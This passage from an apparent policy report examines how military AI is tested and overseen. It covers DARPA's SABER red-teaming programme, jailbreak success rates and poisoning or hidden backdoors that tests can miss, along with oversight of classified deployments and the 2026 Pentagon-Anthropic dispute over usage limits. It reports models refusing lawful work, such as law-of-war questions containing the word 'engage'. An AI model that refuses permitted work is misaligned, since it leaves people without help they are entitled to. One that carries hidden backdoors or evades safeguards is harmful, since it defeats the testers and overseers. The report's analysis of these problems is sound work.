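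Suppose a vehicle averages 20 kilometres per hour normally but only 10 under attack, so *P* is 0.5. If *T* and *C* are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2. The red team could reach its final target of 2.8 by cutting *T* and *C* to about 0.29, without slowing the vehicle any further. A 40 per cent rise in *R* would therefore not show that the attacks had become more damaging, though it would still matter because an enemy can use an attack more often when *T* and *C* are lower.

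DARPA's slides for bidders appear to contain two errors. They describe 1/*R* as a proxy for security risk, although it falls as attacks become more effective. They also list the drone's mission failure rate as the measure under attack, which would lower the red team's score when more missions failed. DARPA may have since corrected both.

No results from SABER were public by early December 2026. DARPA held a meeting for bidders on the planned 24-month programme in March 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 2026. One went to BAE Systems for $3.9 million, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and another to Lockheed Martin for up to $4.7 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks.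 If the schedule started in February 2026, the four months of preparation and the first exercise would end around March 2027.

SABER will leave some questions open even if it succeeds. It covers "discriminative" AI, which classifies or detects things, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models from the exercises. The program includes jamming that makes the AI fail but excludes jamming that has only traditional effects.

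### Realistic opponents for the test range

A red team also needs realistic enemy equipment. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2025, lists many shortages. Testers need more jammers, and more kinds of them, to imitate attacks on radar, satellite navigation and data links. They also need enough movable copies of enemy air-defence vehicles, with accurate coatings, camouflage and decoys. Similar copies of enemy tanks would make a much harder test for the tank-hunting drone than vehicles parked in the open.

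Simulations have a similar problem because rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. DOT&E wants a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, but a simulated enemy several years out of date would make a system look safer than it is.

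The office also wants more cyber red teams and more people who understand attack and defence with machine learning. The testing workforce has been cut, and the office plans to study the effect of those cuts. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its director called for "significant and sustained investments" in test infrastructure, partly to imitate threats that use AI. Such a threat could change its decoys or jamming during a trial, so testers would have to record how the opponent adapted as well as whether the weapon worked.

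### Do the findings carry over to new attacks?

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that none exists, because another team might have succeeded with different methods or an extra week.

Recent research on language models gives little reason to expect a test score to hold for new attacks. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that this rate depends on the session and may not be reproducible, so testers need repeated runs even for a rough value. In the studies it reviews, safeguards' performance varied drastically with the style of attack. On unfamiliar attacks, simple methods sometimes matched or outperformed the most advanced detectors.

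Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of one style of attack and 40 per cent of another. If nine-tenths of the test attacks are of the first style, the safeguard will block about 93 per cent of them overall. But the enemy chooses the mixture, as with the netting, and one who uses only the second style will get through 60 per cent of the time.

Results from chatbot tests are even harder to apply to weapons. *RedPhys* (2026) explains that chatbot testers look for harmful content such as misinformation, whereas software in the physical world can fail by choosing a bad plan or misjudging whether it has completed a task. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) find that most current exercises look for flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and surroundings interact. They recommend testing the whole system throughout its development, as well as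 the model. DARPA was also cautious. When a prospective SABER bidder asked about experience with language models, it answered that there was "likely some relevance".

No public study seems to have tested whether defences built after one military red-teaming exercise withstand the next. SABER's repeated experiments could provide some evidence if the developers fix weaknesses between experiments and DARPA publishes the scores. Until then, red-team findings are best used to decide what to repair and which attacks to repeat after each update, since retraining can bring back an old weakness.

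### One model in many systems

Military use of commercial models adds a different danger, because one weakness could affect many systems at once. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that failing to separate commercial and military models gives attackers new routes through the supply chain to data and model parameters. They also argue that a model trained for general tasks has more ways to fail than one trained only for a military purpose, and that the safeguards companies add after red-teaming have repeatedly proved brittle. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

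A public model also lets the enemy practise. The 299 attempts would be slow and dangerous against drones in flight, but they might take an afternoon in an office on a copy of the model or a closely related one.

The best reply is that a popular model has millions of users and many hostile researchers looking for its faults. When they find one, its maker can fix it for everyone. One study in the review by Srivastava and colleagues draws on red-teaming of 100 generative AI products. A small defence supplier with its own model is unlikely to get nearly as much scrutiny, and if it keeps the model secret, the enemy may be the first to find its faults.

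Both arguments can be right, because they concern different risks. Suppose a force has ten systems. If each uses its own model, each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a serious weakness that the enemy can exploit. If all ten share one heavily tested model, that model has a 2 per cent chance of containing such a weakness, but any weakness affects all ten systems.

| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
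|---|---|---|
| Average number of systems the enemy can defeat | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that it can defeat at least one | 65% | 2% |
| Chance that it can defeat all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 2% |

The shared model is better if a single breach would be disastrous, for example when any one of ten office systems could leak the same secret plans. Separate models are better if the force could cope with losing one type of drone but not every type on the same night. The figure of 1 in 10 billion is too optimistic, though, because supposedly separate models often share training data or open-source software.

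The reply is also stronger for some weaknesses than for others. Civilian users will probably discover that a chatbot obeys instructions hidden in a document, and the company that makes it has commercial reasons to fix the problem. They are much less likely to discover that a vision model overlooks tanks under a particular kind of netting.

Even a good patch helps only after it reaches the military's copy. That copy may be on a classified network or inside a drone, and testers have to check that the update hasn't broken anything else. If the company has already announced the fix, the enemy knows about the weakness while the old version is still in service.

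## What can be checked when a system and its use are secret?

Once a model is running on a classified network, most of the people who might find its faults can no longer examine it. Civilian frameworks rely heavily on those people. Customers read published model cards, outside auditors check the makers' claims, researchers collect failures in public databases, and companies consult the people their systems affect. A military team has to find another way to do each of these jobs or leave it undone.

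### Cards, audits, incidents and consultation

A full model card for the tank-hunting drone would help the enemy as much as the crew. If it showed that the drone finds 95 per cent of tanks in the open but only 40 per cent under one kind of netting, the enemy would know which netting to use. The Pentagon can still write the card and give it to crews and testers with security clearances, who need it most. But no outside researcher will be able to read it and spot a flaw, such as all the snow pictures coming from a single week. The Pentagon could also publish a shorter card with the intended uses, the forbidden ones and the name of the office that did the testing. The enemy would learn very little from it.

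Secrecy keeps out most auditors, but some have clearances, including the Pentagon's inspector general, DOT&E, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. A clearance gives auditors access but does not make them independent. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was taking a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models. NSA staff can test a model against secret threats unknown to university laboratories. But the NSA belongs to the Pentagon and is a likely customer for the models it tests, and its deputy director did not say which companies take part.

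In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess NSPM-11 separately. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes a move from voluntary testing through NIST, a civilian body, to testing by the security agencies. He wants Congress to pay for independent evaluation.

Public incident databases depend on news reports, complaints and lawsuits, and a classified failure rarely produces any of these. A strike that kills civilians is a partial exception, because people can see the result. Groups such as Airwars can count the dead without access to classified information, but they usually can't find out whether software recommended the target.

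Consultation is probably the hardest practice to preserve. A team can't ask farmers about a drone without revealing which valley it will search. It can consult lawyers, regional specialists and aid workers from similar wars, and it can discuss a type of weapon in public without naming a mission. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks suggests that the public can influence secret systems indirectly, by giving its views on unclassified ones that may have secret counterparts. This might work for surveillance software that Americans also encounter at home, but it gives farmers abroad much less influence.

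### What the company and the military each see

Deeks's title refers to two obstacles. Users can't see how an AI system reached its answer, and classification stops outsiders seeing how officials used that answer. A commercial model adds a barrier between the company that made it and the force that uses it.

A lawsuit has made one such arrangement unusually public. The AI company Anthropic sued after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and won on most of its claims in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, since March 2025. The entries for the military in this table are partly inference, because the order deals mostly with what the company can do.

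| Information | Anthropic | The military |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in classified use | Cannot see them | Can keep and review them |
| Risk scores that the software records for prompts | Cannot see them | Has to find someone to read them |
| Training data and methods | Knows them | Depends on what the company discloses |
| Changes between one model and the next | Knows what it changed | Has to infer the effects from tests |
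| What happened after the model answered | Cannot see it | Sees it only if someone follows up |

A developer's model may reach military users through other companies. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that Anthropic's model Claude reached classified users through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and a platform made by Palantir, a defence software company. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) cites a source who doubted Anthropic's claim that it could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of its model. Anthropic's later court evidence supports the source, as the company said it had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model.

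The Pentagon, in turn, worried that it could not see inside Anthropic's model. In a March 2026 memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the department would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government also conceded it had no evidence that the company could update a model on Pentagon systems without consent, though it said an audit was under way.

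The concession means that Michael's worry applies generally. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, and the court noted that the government had not explained why these tests would miss hidden biases. That criticism is fair for biases that appear in ordinary use, but less fair for backdoors, which tests can miss just as they miss poisoned data.

### Monitoring after deployment

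Both the NIST framework and SHIELD include monitoring after a system is deployed. In an ordinary commercial service, the company does much of this work. It sees which requests its filters flag, reads complaints and can withdraw a bad model quickly. On a classified network, the military has to do most of this work.

Suppose a model that summarises intelligence reports sometimes drops the word "no", so that "no tanks at the bridge" becomes "tanks at the bridge". First, an analyst has to notice the error by checking the original report. The analyst can't send that report to the company, so a cleared tester has to write unclassified sentences that produce the same mistake. The court explained that Claude models can't be patched like ordinary software, so the company then trains a new model. Finally, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test the replacement. If the error appears only with secret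 jargon, the unclassified sentences won't reproduce it, and the company's engineers will have no example of the error to study.

Michael's memo also warned of "drift", in which a model degrades as its maker introduces new data. According to evidence in court, a deployed Claude model is static and can't change by itself. But its error rate can still rise when conditions change, as the drone's does when the enemy adopts new netting. A static model therefore needs monitoring too, which only the military can do.

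OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes another way to divide the work. Under the agreement, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, and the company operates its own safety software, including classifiers that it can update. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits on use. Cleared staff could shorten the route from the analyst's complaint to a repair, but they are checking their employer's product and can't publish classified findings. The arrangement also can't support a drone that has to recognise tanks after losing its radio link, and OpenAI excludes models on such devices.

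Three months later, the White House may have complicated this approach with NSPM-11. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a stricter classifier counts as a material modification, OpenAI would need the customer's permission to tighten its monitoring of that customer.

### Why test results don't travel

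A drone's pictures of tanks under new camouflage netting may be secret because they reveal how sharp its camera is and where it flew. A developer without cleared staff might receive only a written description. Its engineers could buy some netting and photograph their own lorries, but a model trained on those pictures may still fail on pictures of the tanks. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026) gives federal agencies guidance on using AI with classified and controlled information. Such guidance can keep secrets out of unapproved tools, but it doesn't give the developer the tank pictures it lacks.

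Classification can also prevent military programmes from sharing test results. Suppose ten programmes use the same recognition model, and each runs 300 independent trials without an error. By the rule of three, each can show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. If they could combine their results, the 3,000 error-free trials would lower that bound to 0.1 per cent, provided the test conditions were the same. Staff who can't read other programmes' files may not know whether the conditions matched.

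NSPM-11 gives the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models across "multiple enclaves", meaning separate secure networks. The standard assessment framework Congress has required could also help programmes compare scores without exchanging every test image. Sharing the images more widely makes it more likely that a developer will tune a model to them.

A public test may reveal little about the classified version of the same model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts, but the agency was using the general commercial model, not the government version. Testing the commercial version can also make a model look safer than it is. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, whereas Claude Gov's monitor only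 records scores. Suppose a model by itself refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a commercial filter stops nine of the remaining ten. A public tester would see one request get through, but ten would get through without the filter.

NSPM-11 leaves open how much of the testing outsiders will be able to judge. It ordered standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels" and a classified annex on sensitive national security issues. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* notes that the annex's contents are not public. The White House (2024) also attached a classified annex to the memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced.

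Militaries have good reasons to classify parts of a test method. A list of the decoys that testers use would show an enemy which decoys they had overlooked. The number of trials, the rule for counting a failure and whether the testers are independent would reveal much less. If the Pentagon published these details and kept the decoys and results secret, a statistician could at least judge whether passing the test was evidence that the system worked.

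### A classified record of failures

The Senate committee's proposed incident repository could provide some of the benefits of a public database, mainly by bringing together events that look like isolated accidents within each programme.

Suppose ten programmes each use the same model 1,000 times, the model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 3,000 uses, and people recognise a pattern only after two similar reports. A single programme has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least twice. A repository that receives every report from all ten has about an 85 per cent chance. If crews report only half the mistakes, that chance drops to about 50 per cent, so the repository's value depends a good deal on whether people feel safe reporting to it.

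A House subcommittee draft from May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, describes in more detail how such a reporting system might work. It would protect service members, civilian employees and contractors who report in good faith, and give investigators access to logs and model information. Officials would sort reports by whether they needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For the most serious group, they would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before use of the AI system continued. Events that could foreseeably have caused significant harm would count, so a crew that noticed the drone had boxed a farm lorry might have to report it even if nobody fired.

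Congress would receive an annual unclassified report, with a classified annex if needed. The report would include the number of incidents but not necessarily the number of uses. If incidents rose from 20 to 40, a reader couldn't tell whether the systems had become worse or the armed forces had used them twice as often. The count would also miss any wrongful strike that nobody recognised as wrongful. Neither chamber's proposal had become law by early December 2026.

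In October the NSA (2026), NIST and other agencies published guidance on ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions their users did not intend. The guidance is voluntary and deals with incidents during training and evaluation, so it is of limited help with a targeting aid already in the field.

### Overseers with clearances

Deeks proposes that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI through a law modelled on the covert action statute, or at least require regular reports. A joint committee on AI could provide permanent expert staff. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, supports more reporting but sees a practical difficulty, because a covert operation is a distinct event that officials can report, while targeting software may run all day. Congress would need to define what triggers a report,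 such as any civilian death after a software recommendation or any move to a new kind of target.

As Patel explains, members of Congress may not know which incidents to investigate, because they may not know that AI was involved. Government lawyers also struggle to trace the data when contractors train the models. Inspectors and privacy officers inside the agencies could look more closely, but Patel finds that privacy offices have historically lacked access and resources, and the administration was cutting oversight staff when she wrote.

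Patel therefore also favours an independent expert board inside the executive branch, with access to secrets. Her best evidence that more disclosure is possible comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congress required the government to review that court's important opinions for release, and the public learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules.

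She also wanted unclassified summaries of the inventories of high-impact AI that agencies had to keep under the 2024 memorandum. NSPM-11 has since rescinded that memorandum. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent framework of prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum safeguards. NSPM-11 did order a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, which is to include reporting requirements and be as consistent with civilian rules as is appropriate. That policy could require the inventories again.

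### How nuclear weapons safety kept its reviewers

Nuclear weapons are at least as secret as military AI, yet outsiders have reviewed their safety. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to examine the American arsenal. They had access to classified information and published an unclassified report in which they raised concerns about the explosives and rocket fuel in the Trident II missile. Within the weapons programme, Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design warheads, also review each other's work.

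In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a permanent body that inspects the sites where workers handle warheads and nuclear material. It makes recommendations that the energy secretary has to answer in public, but it can't order a site to close. The law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's work, though the board can see any weapons information it needs. BillTrack50 (2026) lists provisions on the board in the Senate's defence bill for 2027.

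These reviewers had a clear standard to apply. Since 1968 the Pentagon has required that an accident such as a fire or crash have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a nuclear explosion. A Pentagon official, Carl Walske, set this limit, so warheads are another exception to the democratic history of safety limits that Khlaaf and Myers West describe. Independent review is possible even when the limit wasn't set democratically, but it requires some limit, and Directive 3000.09 has none for misidentified targets.

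The comparison is weaker for the machines themselves. A warhead's design changes little over decades, so a review stays useful for years, but engineers may retrain a recognition model every few weeks. An accidental nuclear explosion would also be obvious, whereas a drone strike on the wrong lorry behind enemy lines may be recorded as a success. A panel like Drell's could examine the test methods and incident records for AI targeting and publish its conclusions without the secret figures. However, it would have to repeat its review often and would need its own investigators to find strikes that nobody had reported.

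## Who sets the limits on a commercial model in military use?

A government owns its warheads and can decide who inspects them, but it usually only licenses a commercial AI model, on conditions set by the company that trained it. The company's usage policy restricts what customers may do with the model, and the model is trained to refuse some requests. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether a company may keep such limits on a model in military use.

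### What comes with the model

A usage policy relies on the customer's promise to follow it. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether its tools had played a part in an American strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

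The policy is also weak evidence about performance. A company may prohibit a use because its model is bad at it, or because the company thinks the use is wrong however well the model performs. Permission means only that the company doesn't object, so the clause allowing cyber operations doesn't show how often the model would attack the right computer.

Developers influence the model's behaviour directly by training it to follow people's intentions and certain values. It then tends to do so in situations like those it was trained on. But even an honest and obedient model can make mistakes, such as misreading a map coordinate.

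Refusals come from training or from a separate filter. Unlike a usage policy, a refusal can stop a forbidden use, but the model has only the request to go on, and the request may not state its purpose. A planner could ask for the quickest route past four buildings without mentioning that a drone will fly it, and the model may answer. Models may also refuse lawful work, as some did when questions about the law of war contained words such as "engage".

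A model that refuses fewer requests can look more reliable while giving more wrong answers. Suppose an intelligence cell asks two versions of a model to summarise the same 1,000 reports. The first version refuses to summarise 50 of them. The second summarises those 50 as well, but gets 12 of them wrong.

| | Cautious version | Low-refusal version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct summaries | 920 | 958 |
| Wrong summaries | 30 | 42 |
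| Refusals | 50 | 0 |

If a refusal counts as a failure under NSPM-11's definition of reliability, the cautious version fails 80 times and the other 42. But an analyst who gets a refusal knows to read the report, whereas one who gets a wrong summary may mistake it for a correct one. Which version is better depends on the task, so the buyer has to test which one suits it.

### The order and the refusal

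In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon. That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

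On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the demand to every supplier by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. The order appears in a memorandum on AI strategy, under a heading about "Responsible AI".

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later used the two sides' emails to describe the negotiations. Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued mainly that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible, though it also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

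Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply something essential. Declaring the product a danger is hard to reconcile with compelling its supply as a necessity.

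Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products.

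In the memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael objected that Anthropic wanted limits beyond those in the law and had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that in December the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Even so, having to call would be a serious problem for a commander, because a crew facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

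The government's conduct also made the alleged danger harder to believe. On the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "we are very close here". In April, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its newer model.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures, calling them "likely unlawful" in a ruling reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. On 27 August she decided most of the case for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law at issue in her court deals with the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also noted that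 the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government supply chains. In April it refused to suspend the designation, which it said was prompted by Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two disputed uses. The judges weighed one company's "relatively contained" financial harm against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

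Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September, and the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

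Anthropic could not cause such a shutdown remotely, according to the unrebutted evidence in California. A trained refusal could still interrupt an operation without any action by the company, but testers can measure that risk. If the model refused none of 3,000 independent, realistic and lawful requests, the rule of three would put its refusal rate below about 1 in 1,000. The Pentagon already tested each new Claude model before approving it, so it could have included this check.

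Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts its contractors build, but do not let it forbid those contractors to use Claude in unrelated work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request still seemed to be pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

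The Pentagon was meanwhile replacing Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials expected to finish moving classified work off Claude within weeks and were starting to use frontier models tuned for the military. The 180 days had run out at the start of that month.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. It says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third against high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language OpenAI published permits "all lawful purposes". It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

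The clause is much narrower than the red line, because it might still permit an autonomous weapon that passed the senior review under Directive 3000.09. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the clause would not weaken if the Pentagon loosened the directive later. But the 2023 directive already allowed weapons that passed this review.

OpenAI's technical limits may therefore matter more than its contract. The company argues that its cloud-only models can't power fully autonomous weapons because those need a model on board. That holds for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is less convincing for a program in a data centre that assigns targets to connected drones.

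OpenAI obtained clearer terms on surveillance in an amendment on 2 March. The Pentagon may not deliberately use the system to watch Americans within the United States, including by tracking them with personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. In March, The Intercept (2026) pointed out that without seeing the full contract, outsiders could not tell whether this assurance was binding.

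A document released under freedom-of-information law defined OpenAI's "Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the phrase. The Pentagon says the phrase is not in any active contract.

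Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. It could also have been meant to stop the model from refusing ordinary work, such as summarising a report for an intelligence analyst because the report mentions a bomb. The document did not specify which requests the model should stop refusing.

Google and xAI also agreed to classified use, but the Pentagon had not released those agreements by September. More is known about the four companies' 2025 contracts. According to The Intercept, each company agreed to forecast the risks of its own products for the Pentagon and could receive benchmark datasets for military tasks. Khlaaf objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on its own product's dangers. That is a good reason to have someone else check the forecasts, but without them the Pentagon would know less about the risks.

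### What NSPM-11 requires of vendors

In June, the president issued NSPM-11, which extended the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. The agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, to prevent its use, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

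In that sentence, the exception for government approval seems to apply only to modifications. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the memorandum, applies it to disabling and degrading as well. If a company discovered a dangerous fault, it could ask for permission to switch the model off under the fact sheet's version, whereas on a strict reading of the memorandum only the government could have the means to do so.

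The word "capability" also sets a strict standard. A contract can forbid a company to shut down its servers, but the company keeps the ability to do it. To remove that ability, the government would have to run its own copy of the model on computers the company can't reach. Claude Gov did fairly well by this standard, since Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model. A cloud service that runs under its maker's own safety software would do less well. It is unclear whether a usage policy counts as a capability to prevent use, because Anthropic's policy could not block any use by itself.

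Under the memorandum's second provision, the White House wants agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes the companies' work as subcontractors. An agency may make an exception for up to a year, for example to test a system or meet an operational need, but must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

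The memorandum does not define a pattern or specify how many incidents make one. A company that repeatedly tried to restrict lawful uses could be at risk. The same policies also require AI to be reliable and forbid its use for unlawful surveillance, so a company whose models kept failing could be at risk too.

### What this does to the evidence

One of the vendor clause's two clear benefits for assurance is availability. If an air force relies on a commercial model to warn its crews about hospitals near a target, its assurance case has an obvious defeater, because the company may withdraw the model in the middle of a war. Control over the system can remove that defeater, but testing can't, however accurate the model is.

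The other benefit is that the government can keep the old model running until it has tested a replacement, so the version in use stays the one that testers examined. This benefit depends heavily on the meaning of "materially", which the memorandum does not define. A company might regard a small change to a filter as routine, although it could affect exactly the requests that a targeting cell makes.

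The clause does not preserve the test evidence when the government itself changes supplier. Suppose the Pentagon had approved Claude for 40 tasks after 300 trials of each. The results would not carry over to another company's model, so testers would have to repeat all 12,000 trials on the new one. The White House also wants several suppliers, to avoid depending on one. A second, already approved model would protect availability better than a contract clause, which can't keep a bankrupt company's engineers at work, but approving it would roughly double the testing.

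The military loses an outside check. In Anthropic's case that check was already weak, because the company could not see how the military used its model. Its power lay mainly in refusing terms before signing and withholding the next model afterwards. OpenAI can monitor use more closely, because its own classifiers and cleared staff can look for forbidden uses. The vendor clause therefore threatens more oversight under OpenAI's arrangement than it does with Claude Gov.

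Inspectors general, DOT&E, Congress and the courts can still act, but none of them trained the model. The developer may know of weaknesses that they don't, for example that the model becomes less accurate after several hours on one task. If the developer fears losing contracts, it has a reason to mention such a weakness quietly or not at all.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic. Officers answer through the chain of command to an elected president and to Congress, which writes the laws, but nobody elected Anthropic's board. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" are also imprecise, and if each supplier defined them differently, a commander would have to remember which uses each model allowed. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s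 Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the supplier of a mission-critical system should not keep control over lawful military uses.

This argument is persuasive about who should make the final decision on a lawful operation, but it does not show that the model will work. A model can be wrong one time in 20 even when its use is lawful, and approval from voters or generals does not change that error rate.

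The developer's best argument for setting limits is that it knows how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and did not second-guess the department's expertise in operations. Aircraft makers similarly publish the highest speed and load their tests support. An air force may exceed those limits in an emergency, but it can't then cite the maker's tests as evidence that the wings will hold.

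The comparison supports Anthropic's limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance. A more accurate model would weaken the case against use in weapons, but it could make mass surveillance more intrusive, so the objection to surveillance is mostly about rights. Anthropic also argued that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". It is entitled to decline work on that ground, but values are not engineering evidence. Even on weapons, a developer knows its model's general weaknesses but not how the model performs on a classified task, which only the military can test.

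The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides distinguished a developer's refusal to certify a model for a use from a power to forbid that use. A developer could state in writing that it has no evidence its model can select targets safely, and list the failures it has seen. The Pentagon could still use the model, but a named official would have to record why the Pentagon's own tests justified setting the warning aside. Model cards already have a section for uses that developers advise against. NSPM-11 would not obviously forbid such a warning, since a warning does not disable anything. But Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other companies may hesitate to put their doubts in writing.

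## Are the frameworks binding, and have they changed practice?

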